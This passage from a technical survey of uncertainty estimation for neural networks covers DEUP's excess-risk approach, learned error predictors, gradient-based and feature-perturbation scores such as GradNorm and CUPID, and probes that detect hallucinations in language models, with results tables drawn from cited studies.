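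The training target in this method depends only on the doctors' grades, so it would stay the same if a much worse diagnostic network replaced the first one and made more errors. The method therefore estimates aleatoric uncertainty, as seen by doctors, and not the epistemic uncertainty of any particular network. Gawlikowski and colleagues, however, describe it as a second network that predicts the uncertainty of the first network's predictions.

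### DEUP: total error minus noise

A loss predictor gives the same score to a noisy input and to one that the network has not learned, if the expected losses are equal. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, separate the two by subtraction. DEUP stands for Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction. Its second model $e(x)$ predicts the expected loss from held-out errors, and a separate estimate $a(x)$ gives the loss that even the best possible predictor would have. The difference is the excess risk:

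$$u(x) = e(x) - a(x)$$

For squared error, the expected loss at $x$ is $\sigma^2(x) + (f(x)-\mu(x))^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $f$ the prediction and $\mu$ the true mean. Subtracting the noise variance leaves the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean.

| Case | True mean | Prediction | Noise variance | Expected squared error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
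| Noisy but well learned | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Clean but badly learned | 10 | 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Noisy and badly learned | 10 | 13 | 4 | 13 | 9 |

For cross-entropy, the noise term is the entropy of the true class probabilities, and the excess risk is the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the predicted ones.

Excess risk includes errors that an ensemble cannot reveal because all its members share them, for example when every member can fit only straight lines to a curved relationship. Testing on held-out data reveals these errors because the predictions are compared with real answers. Lahlou and colleagues count this bias as epistemic uncertainty because a better model could remove it. They argue that neural networks have it too, since early stopping and other training choices limit what a network learns.

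The noise estimate is DEUP's weak point. In the last row of the table, estimating the noise variance as 7 instead of 4 would lower the estimated excess risk from 9 to 6. An ordinary variance head cannot supply the noise estimate, because it counts the error of the prediction as noise. With enough data it would output 13, and the estimated excess risk would be zero.

Lahlou and colleagues propose three ways around this. If the data have no noise, $a(x)$ is zero. If an experimenter can repeat a measurement at the same input, the variance of the repeats estimates the noise. If neither applies, one can skip the subtraction and use the total error as an upper bound. This bound is adequate for ranking inputs only if the noise is about equally strong everywhere.

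Even with repeats, the split between noise and epistemic error depends on what the experimenter repeats. If they toss one of the trick coins from the earlier example several times, it always lands the same way, so the noise is zero and all the error is epistemic. If they instead toss several such coins once each, the results differ, so all the error counts as noise.

Predicted errors also go out of date when the main network learns from new data. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the second model extra inputs that change with the training set, such as the density of training data around $x$ and the variance from another uncertainty method. In their tests, $x$ alone was not enough. With these additions, training takes about as much computation as training five networks.

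The main image experiment used images of house numbers from SVHN to test a network trained on CIFAR-10. The network made a separate yes-or-no prediction for each of the ten classes. The correct prediction for a house number was "no" for every class, so the network's error could be calculated. The table compares how well each method ranked these errors and how well it detected the house numbers.

| Method | Rank correlation with the error | Detection AUROC |
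|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.287 | 0.894 |
| DUQ | 0.376 | 0.927 |
| DUE | 0.378 | 0.929 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.381 | 0.933 |
| DEUP | 0.426 | 0.933 |

DEUP ranked the errors best and matched the ensemble at detection. It used DUE's variance as one of its inputs, so the improvement over DUE came from learning how that variance and the density relate to actual errors. The second model's training data also included errors on unfamiliar images, because Lahlou and colleagues left out whole classes when they collected those errors. They did not subtract noise, so the experiment tests the error predictor but not the separation of the two kinds of uncertainty.

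DEUP also helped to choose which experiments to run. On a ten-dimensional test function with many local peaks, a search using DEUP consistently found the global maximum, while one using a standard Gaussian process got stuck. The function has no noise, so this test avoided the method's main difficulty. On real data about combinations of cancer drugs, DEUP predicted the size of the actual errors better than an ensemble, whose predictions were too small.

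### Copying the spread of many runs

A head can also learn to predict how much an ensemble's members or dropout samples disagree. The compute-heavy runs are then needed only to produce training targets. Shen and colleagues similarly trained a Dirichlet network to imitate many models, but a separate head leaves the main network unchanged.

*FoMo-X* (Klüttermann, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) added such a head to FoMo-0D, a transformer that finds outliers in tables. FoMo-0D reads a set of normal rows together with a new row and outputs the probability that the new row is an outlier, without training on the table first. The researchers ran FoMo-0D ten times with dropout and calculated the standard deviation of the ten probabilities. They trained the head to predict the logarithm of this value from the features of a single run without dropout. All the training tables came from a simulator, so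 they needed no labelled real data.

On new simulated tables, the head's ranking of the rows correlated at about 0.99 with the ranking from dropout. On most of the 47 real datasets, the correlation was at least 0.9. This head and a second one, which grades how extreme an outlier is, together added less than 2% to the computation time.

These correlations show that the head closely reproduces dropout's uncertainty estimates, but they don't show that those estimates identify the detector's mistakes. If all ten dropout runs produce the same wrong answer, even a head that reproduces the estimates perfectly outputs no uncertainty.

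### Inputs that are new to both models

The second model can be just as unreliable on an unfamiliar input as the first. If the second model is a head that uses the first model's features, feature collapse can make an unfamiliar input look like a familiar one to the head. Even if the features differ, the head may not have been trained to predict errors on such inputs.

Loss predictors trained only on familiar data can miss epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues trained one on ImageNet-21k and applied it to 12 other image datasets. It ranked errors usefully on 11 of them, and its scores rose when they blurred or covered parts of the images. Its scores were also higher for images that people found ambiguous, with an AUROC of 0.70. But they were no higher on unfamiliar datasets than on familiar ones. *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (2024) concludes that such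 scores represent only aleatoric uncertainty. It describes this as an advantage, because a high epistemic score on every new dataset could hide which images are unclear.

Some error predictors transfer to new data. *Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion* (2025) trained one for a text generator on a single collection of web text. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.98 on simple stories and only a moderate decline on harder material such as Python code. For language models, *Legible Failures* (2026) found that a fixed error probe kept an average advantage of 0.10 over the model's own confidence under three kinds of shift.

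An added head may predict some targets well but not others. Klüttermann and colleagues trained another head to predict how accurately FoMo-0D would detect outliers in a whole table. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.95 with the true accuracy on simulated tables, but −0.01 on real ones. They suspect that the head relied on patterns specific to the simulated tables. The dropout head had an easier task because its target depends only on the network and its inputs. Accuracy also depends on which rows are actually outliers, and real tables can differ from simulated ones in this respect.

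Some changes are impossible to detect from the second model's scores, however well it was trained. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, considers a fixed error predictor $g$ that scores a batch of $N$ inputs. A monitor sees only these scores and has to decide whether conditions have changed. If the old and new conditions are equally likely, its accuracy is at most

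$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\delta_N)$$

where $\delta_N$ measures how much the distribution of the batch's inputs has changed, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. With $\delta_N = 0.2$, no monitor can be right more than 60% of the time. If only the correct answers change, $\delta_N$ is zero. The scores then have exactly the same distribution as before, and no average, maximum or other summary of them can beat chance.

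In an experiment with CIFAR-10, the combined scores of 10,000 images detected visible corruption with an AUROC of 0.955. When Sanderink changed the labels but not the images, the AUROC was exactly 0.5. Sanderink acknowledges that research on changing data streams had already established that such changes cannot be detected without the correct labels.

The bound limits how well scores alone can detect a change, but the scores may still rank individual predictions usefully. Sanderink studied a model that ranks up to 100 US shares by expected return. An error predictor based on DEUP gave some information about which shares the model would rank wrongly, but its scores, combined over all shares, identified the model's bad days with an AUROC of only about 0.55. A monitor based mainly on the accuracy of recent rankings reached 0.72, but it reacts late because each ranking takes 20 trading days to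 evaluate.

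## Gradients and altered features as signs of uncertainty

One can measure how easily a network's prediction would change, instead of training a second model on past errors. The prediction is doubtful if slightly different weights that fit the training data about as well would overturn it. Gradients measure this sensitivity for all the weights at once, while CUPID alters the features and measures how much the output changes.

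### The predicted class as a stand-in for the label

During training, the gradient of the loss shows how the weights would have to change to fit an example better. Computing it requires a label, which a new input lacks. Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018), in *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*, therefore use the predicted class as the label and measure the size of the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights. A large gradient means that the network would have to change a lot to fit even its own prediction, which they call "re-learning stress".

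For the last layer, the gradient has a simple formula, which Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019) derive in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*. Let $h$ be the feature vector and $W_k$ the weights for class $k$, so that the logit is $z_k = W_k \cdot h$. Write $e_k = 1$ for the predicted class and 0 for the others. The derivative of the loss with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k - e_k$, and the chain rule multiplies it by $h$:

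$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_k} = (p_k - e_k)\,h \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}\right\| = \|p-e\|\cdot\|h\|$$

The score is the distance between the probabilities and the predicted label, multiplied by the length of the feature vector. With probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and predicted label (1, 0, 0), the difference is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), which has length $\sqrt{0.14} = 0.374$. A feature vector of length 5 gives a score of about 1.9, and one of length 10 gives about 3.7.

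If the predicted class is wrong, the true label would produce a larger gradient. In the example with length 5, the gradient would have length 5.3 if the second class were the label and 5.8 if the third were. Ash and colleagues prove that the predicted class always gives the shortest gradient, so the score is a cautious estimate of how much the true label would change the last layer. Their active-learning algorithm picks examples whose gradients are large and point in different directions.

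### What the gradient adds to confidence

The distance $\|p-e\|$ depends only on the class probabilities. With two classes it equals $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_{\text{top}})$, so it ranks inputs exactly as plain confidence does. The last-layer score adds only the length of the feature vector, which can make the score less reliable. In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, Huang, Geng and Li (2021) found that familiar images tend to have larger feature values than unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar image's less confident probabilities therefore tend to raise the score, while its shorter feature vector tends to lower it. In their tests, the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped heavily.

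Oberdiek and colleagues also found little gain in their early results. They trained ten small networks on handwritten digits and used AUROC to compare how well the scores detected misclassified digits and three kinds of unfamiliar images.

| Score | Misclassified digits | Letters | CIFAR-10 photographs | Noise images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.978 | 0.876 | 0.991 | 0.930 |
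| Softmax entropy | 0.977 | 0.884 | 0.994 | 0.935 |
| Gradient length | 0.978 | 0.873 | 0.983 | 0.911 |

A small neural network then learned to recognise wrong predictions using entropy and several gradient statistics from every layer. When its training data included 200 examples from each of three unfamiliar sources, it reached 0.966 on a mixture of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.958 for the highest softmax probability. Without those examples, it reached 0.806.

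Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, computed gradients using a label that marks every class as correct, which no training example has. They reasoned that a familiar image would only require the network to connect known features with this label, while an unfamiliar one would also require new features. They trained a small detector on the squared gradient length for each set of weights. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.998 on SVHN and 0.932 on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. The Mahalanobis score with both of its additions reached 0.971 and 0.997, respectively. The detector also recognised mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, but its AUROC on traffic signs with the weakest noise was 0.502, no better than guessing.

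Huang and colleagues object that the detector was trained and tested on data from the same unfamiliar datasets. The high scores therefore show that gradients differ between two known datasets, but not that a large gradient indicates uncertainty about an arbitrary input.

Their own method, GradNorm, needs no detector. It replaces the predicted label with equal probabilities for all $K$ classes and adds up the absolute values of the last-layer gradient:

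$$S = \Big(\sum_i |h_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_k \Big|p_k - \frac{1}{K}\Big|\Big)$$

A large gradient now indicates a familiar input, because confident probabilities are far from uniform. Both factors therefore tend to be larger for familiar inputs. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the two factors together reached an average AUROC of 0.863 over four unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.747 for the feature factor alone and 0.817 for the probability factor.

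The formula contains no gradient, only features and probabilities from the ordinary forward pass. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) concludes that GradNorm works because it combines the two. On six pairs of small datasets, the probability factor alone reached an AUROC of 0.935, against 0.906 for GradNorm. On ImageNet, multiplying the feature factor by the energy score gave 0.879, against 0.864 for GradNorm. Huang and colleagues found that including the gradients of all earlier layers lowered the AUROC on ImageNet from 0.863 to 0.811.

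### From sensitivity to variance

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, give gradients a firmer theoretical basis. They use the gradient of the predicted probability instead of the loss, and approximate how the probability changes as the weights move away from their trained values $\theta^*$:

$$p(\theta) \approx p(\theta^*) + g^\top(\theta-\theta^*), \qquad g = \nabla_\theta\, p(\theta^*)$$

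If the plausible weights have covariance $\Sigma$, the epistemic variance of the probability is $g^\top\Sigma\,g$. Estimating $\Sigma$ requires the training data, which are usually unavailable for large language models. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore assume that all weights are equally uncertain and vary independently. The epistemic estimate is then $\|g\|^2$, up to an unknown constant factor, and the aleatoric estimate is $p(1-p)$.

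With two classes, the chain rule shows how closely the two estimates are connected:

$$\|g\|^2 = \big[p(1-p)\big]^2\,\big\|\nabla_\theta(z_1-z_2)\big\|^2$$

The epistemic estimate is the squared aleatoric estimate times the squared sensitivity of the gap between the logits. For two inputs with the same sensitivity, a 50/50 prediction gets an epistemic score almost eight times as high as a 90/10 prediction, even if the 50/50 prediction correctly describes noise that the network has learned well.

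The formula also shows why gradients do not fix overconfidence far from the training data. As the gap between a ReLU network's logits grows there, the factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially, while the gap's sensitivity grows at most in proportion to the distance from the data. The epistemic score therefore approaches zero, even though it should be highest there.

On small artificial problems, Grünefeld and colleagues compared their epistemic estimate with one from Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples plausible weights but needs a lot of compute. The rank correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. They also tested the assumption of equal uncertainty on a text classifier whose training data they had. Under this assumption, the ranking of inputs had a correlation of 0.979 with the ranking from a covariance based on all topics. Covariances based on a single topic reached only 0.920 to 0.962 because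 they understated the uncertainty on their own topic.

One gradient-based method for language models averages the probabilities of the words in an answer and computes a single gradient for the average. Its combined estimate of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA, where several answers can seem plausible, but was close to chance on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts. *Grad Detect* (2026) instead uses gradient features from each layer to detect a language model's false answers, and outperforms confidence-based scores by 3 to 8 percentage points.

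### CUPID: changing the features

If a layer multiplies its input features $m$ by a weight matrix $W$, a suitable change to $W$ produces the same output as a given change to $m$. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) uses gradients to find the feature dimensions that cause false confidence, then alters them. CUPID, which Xu and Fan published in March 2026, trains a module to alter the features.

The engineer freezes the trained network and inserts the module at one layer. The layers up to that point turn the input into features $m$, and the remaining layers $F$ turn $m$ into the prediction $\hat y = F(m)$. From $m$, the module computes a noise variance $\sigma^2$ and an altered feature vector $m'$. The remaining layers then run a second time, on $m'$, and give $\hat y' = F(m')$. The aleatoric score is $\sigma^2$, and the epistemic score is the change in the output:

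$$U_{\text{epistemic}} = \|\hat y-\hat y'\|_1$$

If the probabilities change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the score is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The system still uses the original prediction.

Training pushes the altered features away from the original ones while keeping the prediction nearly the same. For each example, the epistemic loss is

$$L_{\text{epistemic}} = \|\hat y-\hat y'\|_1 - \lambda_1\|m'-m\|_1$$

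The aleatoric loss has the same form as for a variance head, but uses the altered prediction and the log-variance $s = \ln\sigma^2$:

$$L_{\text{aleatoric}} = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-s}\|y-\hat y'\|_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}s$$

The module minimises $L_{\text{epistemic}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{aleatoric}}$. It starts by nearly copying its input, so that the altered features do not move arbitrarily far from the originals. On the training data, it learns alterations that hardly affect the prediction. On an unfamiliar input, the same kind of alteration may change the prediction.

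For small alterations, the epistemic score is approximately

$$U_{\text{epistemic}} \approx \|J\,(m'-m)\|_1$$

where the matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the features. Xu and Fan read this as sensitivity times deviation. They expect misclassified familiar inputs to have high sensitivity and unfamiliar inputs to have a large deviation. The direction of the alteration matters as well, however. If the output changes by 0.1 per unit of one feature and ignores another, altering the first by 2 gives a score of 0.2, while altering the second by 100 gives zero. Since training rewards large alterations that the later layers ignore, the size of the deviation alone does not measure distance from the training data.

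The term that rewards different features also contributes little. Removing it lowered the epistemic AUROC for unfamiliar images from 0.877 to 0.839 on one dataset, 0.978 to 0.977 on another and 0.898 to 0.875 on a third. The score may therefore work mainly because the module copies unfamiliar features less accurately.

CUPID needs a second partial forward pass at test time but no backward pass. The gradient methods differ in this respect.

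| Score | Backward pass at test time? | Second forward pass at test time? |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer gradient, including GradNorm | Not necessary, because the formula uses only features and probabilities | No |
| Gradients of earlier layers, as in the methods of Oberdiek, Lee and AlRegib, and Grünefeld | Yes | No |
| CUPID | No | Yes, through the layers after the module |

*GraN* (2020) uses both gradients from every layer and an altered input. It smooths the input, runs the network again and computes the gradients with the originally predicted class as the label. If a slight disturbance in the input caused the original prediction, smoothing removes the disturbance and the gradients grow.

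### Whether CUPID separates noise from ignorance

Xu and Fan tested CUPID on detecting the eye disease glaucoma in photographs of the retina and on sorting skin lesions into seven classes. They inserted the module after the last residual block of a ResNet-18. The table gives the AUROC for detecting misclassified images.

| Method | Glaucoma | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| CUPID, aleatoric | 0.870 | 0.769 |
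| CUPID, epistemic | 0.769 | 0.855 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.829 | 0.793 |
| Dropout with adaptive rates (Rate-in) | 0.815 | 0.846 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.768 | 0.829 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.503 | 0.837 |

CUPID had the best score on each task, though its lead on skin lesions was small. The comparison is imperfect because only Rate-in shares CUPID's base network, and different classifiers make different mistakes.

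Xu and Fan conclude that the main source of uncertainty is noise in the glaucoma task and ignorance in the skin lesion task. They cite the glaucoma images' lower signal-to-noise ratio (5.4 against 12.8 decibels) and the skin dataset's larger number of classes and very uneven class sizes. But they calculated the ratio from pixel values across the whole dataset, which does not measure how ambiguous the diagnoses are. Both kinds of uncertainty cause errors, so detecting errors successfully does not show which kind an output measures. The aleatoric output, like a variance head, also includes the network's own mistakes in its estimate of noise.

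Some results are consistent with the two scores measuring different kinds of uncertainty. In a one-dimensional regression test, the aleatoric score was higher where the data were noisier, and the epistemic score was higher in gaps in the data and at its edges. When CUPID was applied to a network that sharpens photographs, the aleatoric score tracked the network's errors better on ordinary photographs. The epistemic score tracked them better on brain scans, which the network had not seen in training.

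Results on unfamiliar images are less consistent. The module trained on glaucoma images was tested on two other sets of retinal photographs, PAPILA and ACRIMA, and on everyday photographs from CIFAR-10.

| Unfamiliar images | Aleatoric AUROC | Epistemic AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PAPILA (darker and redder retinal images) | 0.379 | 0.877 |
| ACRIMA (retinal images cropped around the optic disc) | 0.717 | 0.978 |
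| CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.898 |

The aleatoric score detected CIFAR-10 images, such as frogs and aeroplanes, better than the epistemic score did, although the PAPILA result is what one would expect if only the epistemic score responded to unfamiliarity. Xu and Fan explain that the aleatoric score is high in regions of feature space that are both underrepresented and unpredictable, but underrepresentation is a cause of epistemic uncertainty.

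The scores also depend on the design of the module. When Xu and Fan trained the epistemic output without the aleatoric one, its AUROC on PAPILA fell from 0.877 to 0.771. When they moved the complete module to an earlier layer, the AUROC for errors on the glaucoma images fell from 0.870 to 0.805 for the aleatoric output and rose from 0.769 to 0.789 for the epistemic output. The gap between the two outputs, which had suggested that the errors came mostly from noise, shrank from 0.101 to 0.016 even though the images and the classifier were the same.

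## Language models: token probabilities, stated confidence and probes

The choice between internal and external estimates also arises for language models, whose false answers, called hallucinations, often read as fluently as their true ones. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the system picks one, often with some randomness.

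Internal estimates come from token probabilities or from the model's stated confidence. An external estimate usually comes from a probe, a small classifier whose inputs are a frozen model's hidden states (its features at a chosen layer and token). GAPA also leaves the model unchanged, but it measures distance from stored text, whereas a probe learns from labelled examples.

### Confidence in the model's own output

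The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$:

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}, x)$$

If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. Long answers have low products even when every token is likely, so most scores correct for length. Perplexity, for example, is $p(s \mid x)^{-1/n}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens, which gives 1.41 for this answer.

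Stated confidence is a number the model writes in its reply, such as "80%". In self-evaluation, the model receives its own answer and a question about whether it is true, and the uncertainty estimate is the probability it assigns to the token "False". A user can get stated confidence from any chat service, but self-evaluation requires access to token probabilities.

Training can improve such estimates. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned large models to output the chance that they would answer a question correctly (described in Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024, *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*). The estimates remained accurate on new kinds of questions and tended to rise when the prompt contained helpful hints. In the same year, Lin and colleagues got similar results by training models to state in words their confidence about arithmetic. Fine-tuning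 changes the weights, so it can also change the answers.

### One factual and one open prompt

Token entropy, the spread of the probabilities for the next token, does not show why a model is uncertain. Ahdritz and colleagues illustrate this with Sweden's largest lake. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" leaves little choice for the next word, while "Vänern is" has many natural continuations. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between "Sweden" and "Finland" after the first text, and between "a" and "the" after the second. The entropy is one bit in both cases. More training could remove the uncertainty about the country but not about the article, because people write both "a" and "the".

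A model can also word the same factual answer in different ways. "Paris" and "It's Paris" start with different tokens but mean the same thing, so token entropy can be high even when the model always gives the same answer.

### Semantic entropy and a probe that predicts it

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning rather than wording. Kuhn, Farquhar and colleagues developed the method, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes it. The system samples several answers to the same question, typically ten, and a second language model groups together answers that imply each other. In the simplest version, the score is the entropy of the distribution of answers across the groups.

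The next table applies this to ten answers to the question of what the capital of France is.

| Sampled answers | Entropy of the wordings (nats) | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" (5), "It's Paris" (3), "The capital of France is Paris" (2) | 1.03 | 0 |
| "Naples" (5), "Rome" (3), "Berlin" (2) | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Semantic entropy ignores differences in wording, but it does not distinguish uncertainty about the answer from a question that has many correct answers. A request to name any Swedish lake can produce ten different correct answers and a high score. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the score is zero, just as an ensemble shows no disagreement when its members all make the same mistake.

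Kossen and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict semantic entropy from a single pass. They calculated the semantic entropy of many questions, divided the values into high and low, and fitted a logistic regression to one hidden state per question. Training requires sampling but no reference answers. The probe predicted high semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. The AUROCs were only slightly lower when the hidden state was taken from before the model began its answer. On a set of biomedical questions, part of the success probably came from detecting yes-or-no questions, whose answers can have few different meanings.

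In another test, Llama-2-7B received a passage that contained the answer to each question. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training had included no such passages.

Kossen and colleagues compared how well the semantic entropy probe and a probe trained on labels of right and wrong detect wrong answers. The two did about equally well on familiar question sets. On new ones, the semantic entropy probe had the higher AUROC, by 0.02 to 0.11 depending on the model, though sampling ten answers still worked better. One explanation they offer is that hidden states represent the model's uncertainty more directly than they represent correctness, which depends on facts outside the model.

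### A larger model as the yardstick

Ahdritz and colleagues tried to separate uncertainty due to missing knowledge (epistemic) from uncertainty due to ambiguity (aleatoric) for individual tokens. They gave the same text to a small and a large model and selected tokens for which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. They labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic if the large model's entropy was close to zero, and aleatoric if it was also between 2 and 3 bits. They then trained a linear probe to predict this label from the small model's hidden state alone. They balanced the two classes and matched the preceding tokens so that the probe could not rely on simple cues such as a full stop.

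The probes learned from Wikipedia articles only. The table gives their AUROCs on Wikipedia and on three other kinds of text.

| Test text | LLaMA 7B, compared with 30B | LLaMA 7B, compared with 65B | Pythia 1.4B, compared with 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Computer code | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| European Parliament debates | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

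The small LLaMA model's own entropy reached only 0.54 on Wikipedia. However, the test left out tokens for which the large model's entropy was intermediate. When Ahdritz and colleagues included them, accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair fell from 85% to about 75%.

The labels depend on the large model. If neither model has learned a fact, the method counts the small model's uncertainty as aleatoric, but an even larger model could change that label. This illustrates Gillis and Trappenberg's point that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention.

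Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no trained probe. They completed the prompt with one of the model's likely next tokens, then repeated the prompt and checked whether the model copied the completion. Copying suggests ignorance, much as an improved second answer does in pair prediction. The method's AUROC was about 0.7 for LLaMA 7B but close to chance for Pythia models.

### Comparisons on the same answers

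Newer studies compare many methods on the same answers. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 methods with four language models on 17 datasets. The table gives average AUROCs for detecting wrong answers in question answering. SAPLMA is a small neural network trained on hidden states, with each answer labelled right or wrong.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
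|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.644 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

SAPLMA had or shared the best score in this table for every model, but its lead over self-evaluation on Qwen3-14B was negligible. It reached 0.86 to 0.93 when the models had to call software tools, while no method exceeded 0.70 on summaries for any model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, a 2026 paper on self-verification, also stresses that no single uncertainty measure is reliable across all tasks.

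Sampling can still be useful despite the weak results for semantic entropy. A method that directly compares the sampled answers with the main one did better than semantic entropy for all four models. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) evaluated 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming, with models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. Two measures of agreement among sampled answers did best overall.

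Stated confidence can look more reliable than it is if the test includes replies such as "I don't know". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) finds that verbal signals are the best uncertainty signals for detecting such admissions but the worst for detecting confabulations. Signals from hidden states detect confabulations best. OpenHalDet excludes replies in which the model declines to answer, so they do not inflate its scores for stated confidence.

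### New subjects

OpenHalDet trains its probes on 60% of each dataset and tests them on another 20% of the same dataset, so it does not show how well the probes would work on a new subject. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes often learn to recognise the task instead of the error. The paper uses RAGTruth, a dataset in which models answer questions, write summaries and turn structured data into text. LLaMA-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the structured-data tasks, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries.

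A rule that flagged every structured-data task, regardless of the answer, reached an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.714 for the semantic entropy probe and 0.704 for SAPLMA. A linear probe could identify the structured-data tasks perfectly from the hidden states, so the hidden states contained the information needed for this shortcut. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression on RAGTruth and tested it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, its AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.514. SAPLMA reached 0.552 on SQuAD.

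This objection still applies when probes score highly within one dataset. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 on HaluEval, a question-answering dataset, and 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA. In *HACK* (2025), probes lost less than 5% when the researchers changed the prompt setting, but success under different prompts is weaker evidence than success on a new subject.

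In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the shortcuts. They appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was correct. Right and wrong answers each appeared equally often with both words, so an answer's length or style did not predict the label. They trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on HaluEval and on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things.

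| Language model | Test set | Balanced labels | Ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | HaluEval | 0.745 | 0.654 |
| Gemma-2-2b | PopQA | 0.653 | 0.541 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HaluEval | 0.710 | 0.694 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.678 | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HaluEval | 0.678 | 0.607 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.573 | 0.585 |

The probes with balanced labels did better in five of six cases and above chance in all of them. This shows that probes can carry over to some extent, though most of the scores are modest. The two versions read the hidden state at different tokens, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

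Balancing also doesn't rule out every shortcut. Suppose 80% of right answers are short and 80% of wrong answers are long. A probe that accepts "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones is correct 80% of the time without any information about the facts. Results on new datasets are therefore better evidence than the design of the labels.

Bhandari and colleagues also found that small neural networks beat the best linear probes by 0.05 to 0.10 on TriviaQA. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found instead that a logistic regression, which reached 0.952 on paired examples, matched or beat twelve more complex designs. The labels may explain part of the disagreement. Whether "True" is correct depends on the combination of the word and the answer, and a linear probe can detect this only if the language model's hidden states already combine the two.

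More elaborate probes have had mixed results. *ICR Probe* (2025) tracks how hidden states change from layer to layer and reports AUROCs of at least 0.66 on unseen datasets, higher than those of SAPLMA and the semantic entropy probe. In OpenHalDet, however, the method reached only 0.58 to 0.61 on question answering, even though it was trained on examples from each dataset.

### Long answers

A long answer can mix true and false details, so one score for the whole text is of limited use. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag false names, dates and citations as the model writes them. Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, supplied the labels by checking each item with a web search. From the hidden state $h_i$ at token $i$, the probe calculates a probability of error, and an item $s$ gets the highest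 value among its tokens:

$$p_i = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h_i + b), \qquad \text{score}(s) = \max_{i \in s}\, p_i$$

The maximum is useful because in a phrase such as "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong.

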